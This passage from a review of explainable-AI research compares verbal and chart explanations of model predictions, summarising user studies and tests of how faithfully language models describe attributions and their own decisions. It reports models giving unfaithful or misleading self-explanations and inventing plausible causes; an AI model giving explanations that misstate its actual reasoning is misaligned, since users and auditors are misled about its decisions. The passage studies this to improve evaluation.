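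The explanation was a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual. Each came either as coloured bars or as a bulleted list of the same items in words. With a control group that got no explanation, this made seven groups of 20 people for each task.

To measure understanding, Delaunay asked participants to mark the features that the model had used and compared their answers with the features in the explanation. Precision is the share of the marked features that the explanation contained, and recall is the share of the explanation's features that the participant marked. Precision depended heavily on the kind of explanation and hardly at all on the display. The *F* statistic, which is around 1 when a factor makes no difference, was 16.2 and 31.4 in the two tasks for the kind of explanation, but 0.13 and 0.05 for the display. In the obesity task, the median precision was about 0.9 with rules,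 over 0.5 with attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than in the control group.

Counterfactuals may do badly on this measure for a reason that has little to do with understanding. They name only the features whose change would alter the prediction, so a participant who also marks other features may be right about the model but still gets a lower precision score. Delaunay acknowledges that participants couldn't know whether other features had played a part.

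Words had an advantage in recall, but only for some content. In the obesity task, participants found more of the relevant features in text when the explanation was an attribution or a rule, and more in graphics when it was a counterfactual. The reoffending task showed no significant pattern of this kind. If the result holds up, whether words are better than pictures depends on the kind of explanation they present.

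The display seemed to matter more for confidence. In the obesity task, people who saw bars gained more confidence in their answers than people who read the list. Delaunay suspects that graphics look complicated and so give the impression that more effort went into the system. He treats the result as a finding about trust, but the question was about participants' confidence in their own predictions. The questionnaire about trust in the AI showed no difference between the displays in either task.

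The confidence result could also be a fluke. Delaunay tested the effect of the display on nine measures in each of the two tasks, and of these 18 tests, only this one was significant. If the display had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach the same level of significance (1%) about one time in six.

How well participants felt they understood didn't correlate with their precision or recall. A format may therefore make people feel better informed without improving their understanding, which also limits what we can conclude from the public's ratings in the cancer study.

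### When people prefer the picture

Even lay users don't always prefer explanations in words. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, textual or hybrid*, studied how the effect of different explanations depends on users' expertise. According to Rago and colleagues' summary, lay users preferred the visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than the textual ones.

Laypeople liked the picture but would have been better off with the text, which is the reverse of the usual worry about fluent prose. This is a problem both for rejecting verbal explanations because people like them too easily and for treating the popularity of narratives as proof of their quality. The preference can also reverse between studies, perhaps because an attractive picture competes better with text than a technical SHAP plot does.

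### Reasons, announcements and bare numbers

The most direct way to test whether people value the reasons in a verbal explanation is to remove them. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues did this in *The Who in Explainable AI*, using videos of three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. The first gave reasons in conversational language. The second only announced its moves, as in "I will move right". The third displayed its Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of the future reward from each possible move, as numbers without labels.

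Ehsan and colleagues showed the videos to 96 students on an AI course and 53 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after a failure.

The students ranked the robot that gave reasons above both others on all five points. The online workers ranked it clearly above the announcing robot only for friendliness. On confidence, understandability and second chances, they showed no significant preference between the two, but they ranked both above the robot with the numbers. For people without an AI background, then, a sentence did almost as well without a reason as with one.

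This looks like good evidence that laypeople respond to the verbal form itself, and it fits with research on placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no relevant information. However, the announcements did tell people which way the robot was about to go, while the numbers meant nothing to anyone who didn't know what they stood for. Some online workers said they valued the announcements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it intended. The group was also too small to rule out a moderate preference for reasons.

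A language system produced the reasons as if a human had made the moves and was thinking aloud. The robot chose the move with the highest Q-value, so the reasons were not a record of how it decided. They also came with jokes, and participants described this robot as the one with a personality, so the students may have preferred it partly for its humour.

Although the students found the announcements easier to understand, they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. Many assumed that numbers were a sign of a sound algorithm, and some expected to be able to use them to repair the robot, even though they couldn't understand them. Q-values would have been of limited help, since they show which move the robot rates highest but not why.

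The online workers ranked the three robots about equally for intelligence, although they ranked the one with the numbers last on everything else. One worker explained, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." All three robots used the same algorithm, so nothing in their behaviour justified a difference in either group's rankings.

Both words and numbers can therefore lead users to misplace their trust. A number that users can't interpret can make a system look rigorous, just as a fluent sentence can make it look reasonable. People with technical training may be even more susceptible to numbers, since the students in this study gave the numbers more credit than the online workers did. Replacing narratives with SHAP scores doesn't necessarily remove the risk that users trust a system for bad reasons.

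Readers also add meaning to explanations they can follow. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examines how people over-interpret what explanations leave unspecified. Participants answered questions about information that the explanations included or left out. Those who understood more were no better at judging how far to trust their own answers. This complicates matching the content of a chart and a text, because two readers given the same facts may fill the gaps differently.

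### How much of the preference is due to form?

None of these experiments gives a reliable percentage. The best available figure comes from the study by Rago and colleagues, which compared a chart and a text with identical Occlusion-1 content. Form accounts for practically all of the text's advantage in felt understanding among the public and none of it among the students, but the margins of error overlap, so the two groups may not really differ. A rough average of the two groups puts the effect of form at half a point on the scale from 0 to 10, with a plausible range from just below zero to 1.1 points.

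That estimate is for a list of plain sentences with one number in each. Narratives also connect their sentences, which makes wording difficult to separate from content. "Your debts were high, *so* the bank doubted that you could pay" makes a claim about causes that a list of the same facts does not. If researchers remove the "so", they change the information as well as the style.

Neither the cancer study nor Delaunay's experiment asked participants to choose between a chart and a text with the same content, which would have measured preference directly. The closest measure is Delaunay's satisfaction questionnaire, which showed no difference between text and graphics in either task. Each of his participants saw only one format, as did those in the study by Paraschou and colleagues, which also found no significant difference.

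A study could separate wording from content more fully by showing people a bare chart, a chart with captions that contain everything in the narrative, a plain list of the scores in words, and the full narrative. If most people still chose the narrative over the captioned chart, their preference would be for prose. An even split would mean that they preferred the additional content, which a designer could provide in either form. Until someone runs such a test, form could account for anywhere from very little to most of the large majorities for SHAPstories.

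## Do users understand a model better when it is explained in words?

Some good evidence suggests that narratives help people understand the model, whether through their wording or through what they add to the scores, which would justify their popularity. Part of the reason is that laypeople often do badly with attribution charts, so even a mediocre text can improve on them.

### How researchers test understanding

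Some researchers ask users factual questions about an explanation, such as which feature counted most against an applicant. These questions test whether users understood the explanation, but not whether they could predict the model's decision on the next applicant.

Simulatability tests measure how well people understand a model by having them predict its output. In a forward simulation, they predict the output for a given input. In a counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, then predict the output after a change to the input. In the loan example, an officer might learn that the applicant's score was 0.44 and that debt lowered it by 0.08. She would then predict whether the model would approve the same applicant with half the debt. The researchers check her prediction by running the model on the altered file.

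The SHAP score compares the applicant's actual debt with an unknown debt, and halving the debt could have quite a different effect. Adding back the 0.08 gives 0.52, which is above the 0.50 needed for approval, but that doesn't show that the applicant would be approved with half the debt. An officer can therefore read the chart correctly and still fail the test.

Forward simulation can also be too easy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that some explanations give the output away, as LIME does when it displays the predicted probability. They therefore had participants study explanations of some cases and predict the model's output on others. They also measured how well people could predict the model after seeing the same examples without explanations. Anyone who knows the true answer can predict a model that is usually right, so Hase and Bansal balanced the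 cases that the model got right with those it got wrong.

### Comprehension questions about loans

The most favourable result for narratives comes from Martens and colleagues. They surveyed 68 laypeople on loan decisions, and each answered the same four questions with a SHAPstory and with a SHAP plot.

| Question | With stories | With plots |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes why the person got this assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
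| How would a change in two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Which statement corresponds to the story or plot? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The 50-point gap on the choice of summary is far too large to be chance, but the question favours stories because the prompt required each one to end with a summary. One published story ends by naming account status, employment, savings and the amount of credit as the deciding factors. A respondent could look for the option that resembled this ending, while someone with a plot had to work out a summary first. A plot with a one-line caption might have done as well.

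The result still matters in practice, because an employee who has to tell a customer why the bank refused a loan needs a summary of this kind. Only a third of respondents could pick the right one from the plot.

The question about changing two features is a better test of whether people understand the model, because it resembles a counterfactual simulation. People did 16.2 points better on this question with stories than with plots. Martens and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage of stories over plots. A two-sided test on the same percentages gives about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The stories' 5.9-point advantage on matching a statement to the explanation was not significant.

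Excluding the summary question, respondents answered correctly about 66% of the time with stories and 55% with plots. This advantage of around 11 points seems a fairer estimate than the 24 points from all three comprehension questions. Even this estimate is uncertain, because each question came with a different loan case, and the cases for the stories may have been easier.

Martens and colleagues also argue that spending more time on an explanation improves accuracy for stories but not for plots, but their estimates don't really support this contrast. Each additional second had almost the same effect for both formats (coefficients of 0.00059 for stories and 0.00061 for plots), although only the estimate for stories was precise enough to be statistically significant.

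The last row shows that respondents were no more likely to agree with the model after reading a story. It doesn't measure understanding, because the credit decision had no correct answer.

### Predicting what a model will do

Menon and colleagues tested simulatability by having 23 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predict the outputs of income classifiers before and after reading explanations. With the one-line rules from MaNtLE, predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19%. With LIME and Anchors, predictions got worse more often than they improved (38% against 15% for LIME, and 31% against 19% for Anchors).

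This strongly supports MaNtLE's explanations, but the wording probably accounts for only part of the result. The difference in scope matters here too, because readers can apply a rule about a group to someone new more easily than they can apply LIME's weights for one person.

The sentences also contained numbers, which seemed clearer than words for expressing confidence. In a pilot study, workers had trouble interpreting quantifiers (words like "seldom" and "certainly"), so Menon and colleagues replaced them with numerical confidence values.

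The percentages also measure how often predictions improved, not how accurate they became. When the researchers applied the rules mechanically to new people, the rules matched the classifiers' outputs only 55% to 57% of the time, although there were two possible outputs. The rules were more helpful than LIME, but they were still a rough guide to the models.

LIME did much better in the experiment by Hase and Bansal, even though it used the same census income data. It raised participants' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 20.1 points. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates and required them to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve concepts such as conditional probability.

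Training could plausibly explain the difference between the two studies. If it does, feature attributions can teach people about a model once they know how to read them, and the argument for using words applies mainly to laypeople. But both samples were small, and the gain from LIME was one of only two significant results among 20 comparisons that Hase and Bansal report, when chance alone would produce about one.

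Self-explanations can also help users predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and the answer from a "robot", which was really a language model. They then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without an explanation and later with one. Some alterations were as small as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Hong and Roth told participants to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own.

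The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, and they also helped language models that took the same test. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. The study compared self-explanations with no explanation, so it doesn't show that they work better than feature attributions.

It also does not show that the explanations were faithful. Suppose the model explains that laptops appeared more than two thousand years after Aristotle. A reader can then guess how it would answer the same question about Plato, even if this fact played no part in its answer about Aristotle. Hong and Roth consider this possibility, that an explanation helps people predict a model without describing how the model works.

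### Why people misread attributions

People can misread a heatmap over a text, even though darker shading simply means that a word counted more. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found that people's judgements of a word's importance are also influenced by things unrelated to its score. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with red shading behind the words. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effects of the words themselves.

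Shading had by far the largest influence on ratings, as it should, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the initial rise occurs because longer words have a larger coloured area, which makes them seem more important. Word length also distorted ratings in a study with 25 German speakers and in another English study that used a real attribution method instead of random shading. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study.

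Some workers also relied on their own opinion of which words should matter. One gave a red-shaded full stop only a 3 because they did not see why it would be important. In the first English study, workers generally gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative feeling, whatever their shading. This is a serious problem for an explanation method, because users need to know when a model relies on punctuation.

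These errors help explain why sentences might do better, but a better chart can also fix some of them. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar above each word, the effect of word length disappeared, though most of the other distortions remained. They did not test sentences, and the worker who doubted that the full stop was important might have found the same claim just as hard to believe in words.

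### Felt understanding and performance

People may also feel that an explanation has helped them when it hasn't. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured the opinions and performance of 286 participants, who answered 14 common-sense questions about imaginary people, such as what kind of pet someone has. A virtual robot suggested an answer to each, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation, and an eighth saw none.

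Two pairs of explanations allow sentences to be compared with tables. The explainability score in the table below is the sum of 30 ratings, each on a seven-point scale, on matters such as whether the participant understood the robot's reasoning.

| Explanation | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| A table of relevance scores for all features | 167 | 61.8 |
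| A sentence giving the share of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A table of probabilities for all answers | 145 | 61.3 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |

The sentence about the most relevant feature scored almost the same as the table of feature scores. The sentence about experts did significantly better than the table of probabilities, although it contained fewer numbers. It also gave participants a reason to believe the answer, because they read that 85% of experts agreed, whereas a probability of 85% describes only the robot.

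Accuracy on the questions did not differ significantly between any groups. Participants who gave their explanation a higher explainability score answered slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.56.

After each question, participants also rated whether they understood the robot's reasoning and whether they agreed with its suggestion. Ratings of understanding correlated at 0.79 with agreement but only 0.13 with accuracy. People who said they understood the robot may largely have meant that they found its answer reasonable. Silva and colleagues advise caution here because each of these measures came from a single item.

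A more basic limitation is that their experiment had no model for participants to understand, because the researchers wrote all the suggestions and explanations by hand. Accuracy showed whether the explanations helped people answer common-sense questions, which they may not need much help with.

Hase and Bansal had studied the same issue with real models two years earlier. They asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour, but these ratings did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped with counterfactual simulation. Explanations that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

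None of the methods in that experiment produced narratives, and most combinations of method and data set had so few participants that a moderate relation between ratings and performance could easily have gone unnoticed. Delaunay's larger experiment is better evidence, and it also found no link between how well participants felt they understood and their measured understanding. Ratings of a narrative are therefore a poor substitute for testing what its readers know.

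### Asking follow-up questions

A conversation lets people ask about whatever they haven't understood. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested this with 120 people who saw explanations of image classifiers. The explanations came from either LIME or Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap over the regions of an image that mattered most. Half the participants chatted with a human expert they believed was an AI system. The others spent 15 minutes reading the explanation by themselves.

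Before and after this, participants looked at explanations for three networks that had given identical answers on five images. They had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new images, with only the explanations to guide them. They also rated how well they understood the explanations, from 1 to 7.

| Group | Correct choices, before and after | Felt understanding, before and after |
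|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 |

The conversations improved both measures, while reading made little difference to the choices. The improvement can't have come simply from using words, because both groups saw a page that already described the method and the explanation in text. Participants seem to have benefited from getting answers to their own questions, many of which were about basic concepts in machine learning. A language model might not provide the same benefit, since experts gave the replies in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues also chose images on which the better networks had more sensible explanations, so the task was easier than judging a network in practice.

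How well participants felt they understood an explanation was a poor guide to whether they could use it. At the start, they rated their understanding of LIME and Grad-CAM about equally, but those with LIME did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, while those with Grad-CAM were right more than 80% of the time. Discussing the explanations with an expert raised these ratings by almost the same amount for both methods. Afterwards, participants who had discussed LIME felt nearly as well informed as those who had discussed Grad-CAM, but still chose the wrong network 47% of the time.

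## How accurate are the explanations in words?

People can also be misinformed because the explanation is wrong. A narrative may misreport the attribution scores, or the scores may misrepresent the model, in which case even an accurate report of them is unfaithful to the model. When a model explains its own output, researchers can check the explanation only against what the model does.

### How a narrative can misreport its scores

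In the invented loan case, income scored +0.22 and debt −0.08. A narrative could contain a wrong sign (the debt helped), a wrong order (the debt mattered more than income), a wrong value (the applicant owes 5,000, when the file has 15,000) or an invented cause (the applicant was refused for being careless with money). It could also leave out the debt. Anyone with the scores and the file can check for all of these errors except invented causes, because the scores don't include causes.

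Martens and colleagues print one of GPT-4's loan narratives together with the applicant's data. The amounts are in Deutsche Marks (DM).

| In the narrative | In the applicant's data | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Young and unemployed | Aged 27, unemployed | Yes |
| "Significant" savings of less than 100 DM | Savings below 100 DM | The amount does, but "significant" is misleading |
| Lives in their own house | Rents | No |
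| Less than a year at this address | Less than a year | Yes |
| Account balance below 0 DM | Below 0 DM | Yes |
| Recently took a loan of 750 DM for education | Credit amount of 750 DM for education | The amount and purpose do, but this seems to be the loan that the model would refuse |
| Took it from a bank where earlier credits were paid off | Has other loans from a bank, and has repaid existing credits on time so far | No, the narrative seems to merge separate entries |

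The house is the clearest mistake. The data also list "real estate" as the applicant's property, which may be what misled GPT-4.

The narrative also makes claims about the scores, for example that the overdrawn account counted most against the applicant. Checking these claims requires the SHAP values as well as the applicant's data. One of them is surprising, since the credit history supposedly counted against someone who had repaid on time. The narrative's last sentence says the model generally emphasizes financial stability, which one applicant's scores can't establish.

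For this example, Martens and colleagues used GPT-4's first response rather than choosing the best of several. They don't report that survey respondents rated it, so its mistakes aren't evidence of how easily people overlook errors.

In another published narrative, about a student who failed mathematics, GPT-4 introduced a cause when it wrote that living within 15 minutes of school and taking paid classes "hint at an effort to improve academically". Paid classes might suggest effort, but a short journey to school hardly does. The prompt called for a plausible, fluent story about why the model *could* have made its prediction, which encourages such additions.

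### Templates and GPT-3.5 on the same heatmaps

Feldhus and colleagues compared templates with GPT-3.5 for putting the same attributions into words. They explained one classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative and another that sorted news articles into four topics. Ten people with degrees and a background in computational linguistics guessed the classifiers' outputs and rated the explanations from 1 to 7. The researchers removed the predicted label from GPT-3.5's texts to avoid giving away the answer.

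| Measure | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, reviews | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Helpfulness, news | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| Ease of understanding, reviews | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding, news | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |
| Correct guesses, reviews | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Correct guesses, news | 80% | 80% | 78% |

GPT-3.5's explanations got the highest ratings throughout, while participants found templates less helpful than heatmaps. The templates are faithful to the scores by design, but GPT-3.5 chose its own words. In one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and in a business article it presented "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores. It also tended to leave out high-scoring words that don't look important, such as function words.

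GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with the signs of word scores in the film reviews. A word's score was positive if it counted toward the predicted label and negative if it counted against it. When the predicted label was "negative sentiment", GPT-3.5 sometimes confused the two meanings of "negative" and treated negative scores as evidence for the label. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its texts about reviews, compared with 100% of those about news, where no label was called "negative sentiment".

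Despite these errors, participants guessed best with GPT-3.5's texts on the reviews, though they guessed slightly worse with them than with the other formats on the news. They could probably work out a review's sentiment from GPT-3.5's comments about its content, even if the texts misdescribed the scores. Correct guesses are therefore weak evidence that a narrative reports its attribution accurately.

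Feldhus and colleagues also had a smaller language model, T5, guess the classifiers' outputs from the explanations alone. T5 guessed correctly for 92% of the news articles and 94% of the reviews when it was given the template explanations, but for only 69% and 81% when it was given GPT-3.5's. They take this to confirm that GPT-3.5's explanations were less faithful.

But the test may have been unfair to GPT-3.5. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 120 articles and 80 reviews in the human study, but the templates' percentages do not, which suggests that the two were tested on different sets of texts. The researchers had deliberately included many of the classifiers' mistakes in the human study (47% of the articles and 25% of the reviews), so T5 probably faced harder cases with GPT-3.5. The specific errors are therefore better evidence than the gap in T5's results.

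### How researchers score narratives automatically

Zytek and colleagues read the narratives themselves and scored each for soundness out of 2, giving 0 for an outright error and 1 for a misleading statement, such as calling a rating of 5 out of 10 "high". GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21 and GPT-4 averaged 1.79. Between 39% and 79% of GPT-3.5's narratives therefore had a fault, depending on how serious the faults were, compared with between 11% and 21% of GPT-4's. But GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher for fluency (0.81 against 0.78). Both models are now several generations old.

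Having people read every narrative is too slow for a bank that sends thousands of letters. *Explingo* instead uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades the narratives. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) use a language model only to extract the order, sign and value that a narrative gives for each feature, and a simple program compares these with the SHAP table. Van den Bulck and colleagues use this second kind of check.

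*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a narrative about four features of a student that contains all three kinds of error. It gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out, reverses the sign for weekend drinking, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. Its sign accuracy is 75%, but its accuracy on order is 50% because the swap puts two features in the wrong place. If it states all four values, its value accuracy is 75%.

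To test their method, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scrambled the SHAP scores behind 60 narratives, and the method flagged every one. It wrongly flagged one of the 53 narratives that they judged correct. They then scored 60 narratives written by each of four language models and 60 written by the research team. The ranges below cover four repeated runs.

| Writer | Order correct | Sign correct | Value correct |
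|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Humans | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

The models were about as accurate as the researchers on signs and values, and they made most of their errors on order. However, these percentages are per feature, and each narrative covered four features. If sign errors occurred independently, an accuracy of 98% would leave about 8% of narratives with at least one wrong sign. An applicant who reads one of these might try to change something that had counted in their favour.

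Accuracy also depended on detailed instructions. When the models got the same data in a shorter prompt with less guidance, their accuracy fell by 6 to 19 percentage points on sign and by 13 to 19 points on order.

Newer systems can repair many such errors. He and Martens send the list of errors back to the language model, which rewrites the narrative, for up to three rounds. They tested five models, including GPT-5. The best result was with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the number of narratives with errors fell by 90%. The check covers only order, signs and values, so a narrative can pass it and still contain an invented cause.

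Omissions also seem manageable. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, the narratives mentioned features that accounted for 94.2% of the total SHAP attribution. This figure does not measure whether the narratives described those features' effects correctly.

Explanations that are accurate on average can also be worse for some social groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues used five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Certain feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements, and these values were more common in some social groups than in others. Using a more accurate model removed this disparity but not a second one. When the prompt disclosed an attribute such as sex or race, the models explained less to some disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. Withholding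 these attributes removed most of the second disparity.

### Errors that make a story more believable

Language models sometimes alter an attribution that conflicts with common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by reversing the signs and the order of the scores before passing them to the models. To report these scores faithfully, a model would have had to write, for instance, that scoring five goals lowered a football team's chance of having the man of the match.

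The researchers had reversed every sign, so a sign in a narrative would match the original only if the model departed from its input. Ordinary mistakes would produce a match about 4% of the time, but between 15% and 31% of the signs matched, depending on the model. In the student data, the models most often changed the sign for past failures, perhaps because it is hard to explain why failing more classes would help someone pass.

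In this experiment the changes happened to restore the truth. But if a real model had learned something strange, such as counting a clean repayment record against applicants, a narrator that corrected the sign would do harm by hiding a fault that the explanation should expose. The test used deliberately absurd inputs, so such corrections are probably much rarer for ordinary attributions, as the high sign accuracies in the table suggest.

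Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tested whether perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability, could detect unreasonable causes. They rewrote 47 assumptions from narratives to sound unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. But it did not rise consistently when language models wrote narratives from the reversed scores, probably because the models wrote plausible justifications for the false claims. Such a measure would have trouble detecting a believable but false cause, since it tests only how likely the wording is and uses no information about the model being explained.

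### When the scores themselves mislead

All of these fidelity checks assume that the attribution is correct, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state. If its scores are wrong, a narrative that reports them perfectly will contain the same errors.

Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.90 to applicants who have a high income or a guarantor, and 0.10 to everyone else. One applicant has both. If a method removes one feature at a time, like the simpler method in the cancer study, the score stays at 0.90 each time, so both features get zero. SHAP also includes what each feature adds when the other is absent. If absence means "no high income" or "no guarantor", each feature adds 0.80 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so each gets the average, +0.40.

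If a narrative accurately described the first attribution, the applicant would read that neither feature made a difference, and if it described the second, that both helped a great deal. The first statement is true in that losing either feature alone would change nothing, but a reader could easily conclude that the applicant needs neither.

SHAP can also credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only income, and the software fills in an unknown income with the average for people with the same education. The average score is 0.50 when neither feature is known, 0.60 when only the applicant's education is known, and 0.80 once income is known. Education adds 0.10 if it is added before income and nothing if it is added after, and SHAP averages the two to give education a score of +0.05. The sentence "Your education raised your score by 0.05" would pass every fidelity check,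 although changing the education in the file would not change the prediction. Under the other common convention, in which the software treats income and education as independent, education would score zero.

These examples show that both problems can happen, but not how often. Researchers have discussed both for real models. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cite Huang and Marques-Silva's criticism of Shapley values as explanations, and work by Krishna and colleagues on the "disagreement problem". A chart of the same scores would be just as misleading, so errors in the attribution are no reason to prefer charts to words. But because of these errors, a bank can't show that its letters are faithful by checking them against SHAP.

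### Do models explain themselves accurately?

A model's explanation of its own predictions avoids the errors of attribution methods but may still be inaccurate. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial data and generated statements about whether features had a positive or negative effect. Some of these statements contradicted the SHAP scores for the same model. For Gemma-2-9B, the statements agreed with the scores 50.0% of the time on average, which is chance level for two directions, and asking for a rationale raised this only to 57.2%. The paper suggests that the statements were based on the features' names instead of on how the models had used the features.

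*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for models that rate the quality of teaching. The sentences that language models named as important for their ratings seldom matched those with the highest SHAP scores. When tested, the sentences the language models chose also changed the ratings less than those SHAP chose, and often unstably, even when the model being tested had chosen the sentences itself. Because SHAP can also be wrong, this second result is better evidence against the self-explanations than the mismatch alone.

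The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They chose pairs that differed in at most two details, and generally took both cases from real data sets because artificial edits can produce nonsensical cases, such as medically impossible patients.

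Five language models, including some of the 18, served as observers. They saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with the model's explanation and once without. Mayne and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

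Here *A* is the share of correct predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 available percentage points, a normalized gain of 30%. The explanations of all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

A minority of explanations, however, were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five observers to the wrong prediction. These made up about 7% of explanations by frontier models (6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2) and about 15% of those by the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B.

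In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid intervening because the numbers were equal. Anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to continue again when the men and women were swapped, but it chose to swerve. In the income task, however, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not, so hidden bias does not seem to be the usual reason for such failures.

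Averages also differed widely by subject, so a good overall result doesn't guarantee a good result for a particular use. The normalized gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

Most of the gain did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, the original explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so about nine-tenths of the gain remained after the replacement.

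They interpret the small advantage as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. This conflicts with Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that a language model has no access to how it reached its answer. But a model might explain its own answers slightly better without any such access. For example, if it associates high cholesterol with heart disease, it will probably use cholesterol in its diagnosis and mention it in the explanation.

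Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and warn that the plausibility can hide unfaithfulness. They also distrust tests that alter the input, since removing a comma can change a language model's answer. Such instability affects Mayne and colleagues' results but doesn't account for most of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, while the explanations produced a gain of 35.6%.

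The two papers are compatible on most points because they address different questions. Mayne and colleagues show that explanations carry useful information on average, while Herrewijnen and colleagues ask whether someone can rely on a particular explanation. As Hong and Roth pointed out, an explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without describing the process behind it. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss simulatability, so their doubts about whether explanations describe that process remain even if the predictions improve.

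If the 7% rate applied to loans, an auditor who read 1,000 self-explanations would predict the model's decisions better overall, even though about 70 of the explanations would be misleading. But an applicant who received one of those 70 would have only that explanation.

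## Can users tell an accurate explanation from an inaccurate one?

Users' preferences could still indicate quality if people noticed errors and liked an explanation less because of them. Testing this requires explanations that differ in accuracy and little else, and few studies compare such explanations. Participants in the experiment by Feldhus and colleagues rated GPT-3.5's texts above templates that reported the scores correctly, but the texts and templates also differed in style and content.

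### Sentences about a smart home

In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) studied a model that infers what someone is doing at home from motion, door and temperature sensors. They used templates to turn the output of four explanation methods into sentences, for example that the person was bathing because a sensor had detected movement in the shower area. The methods were SHAP, Anchors, LIME and LIME+, their own variant of LIME that adds how long each sensor reading lasted.

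| Method | Explanations judged accurate | Users' preference |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 92.2% | No significant difference from Anchors or LIME+ |
| Anchors | 87.4% | No significant difference from SHAP or LIME+ |
| LIME+ | About 73% (worked out from the published test statistics) | No significant difference from SHAP or Anchors |
| LIME | 64.1% | Significantly lower than the other three |

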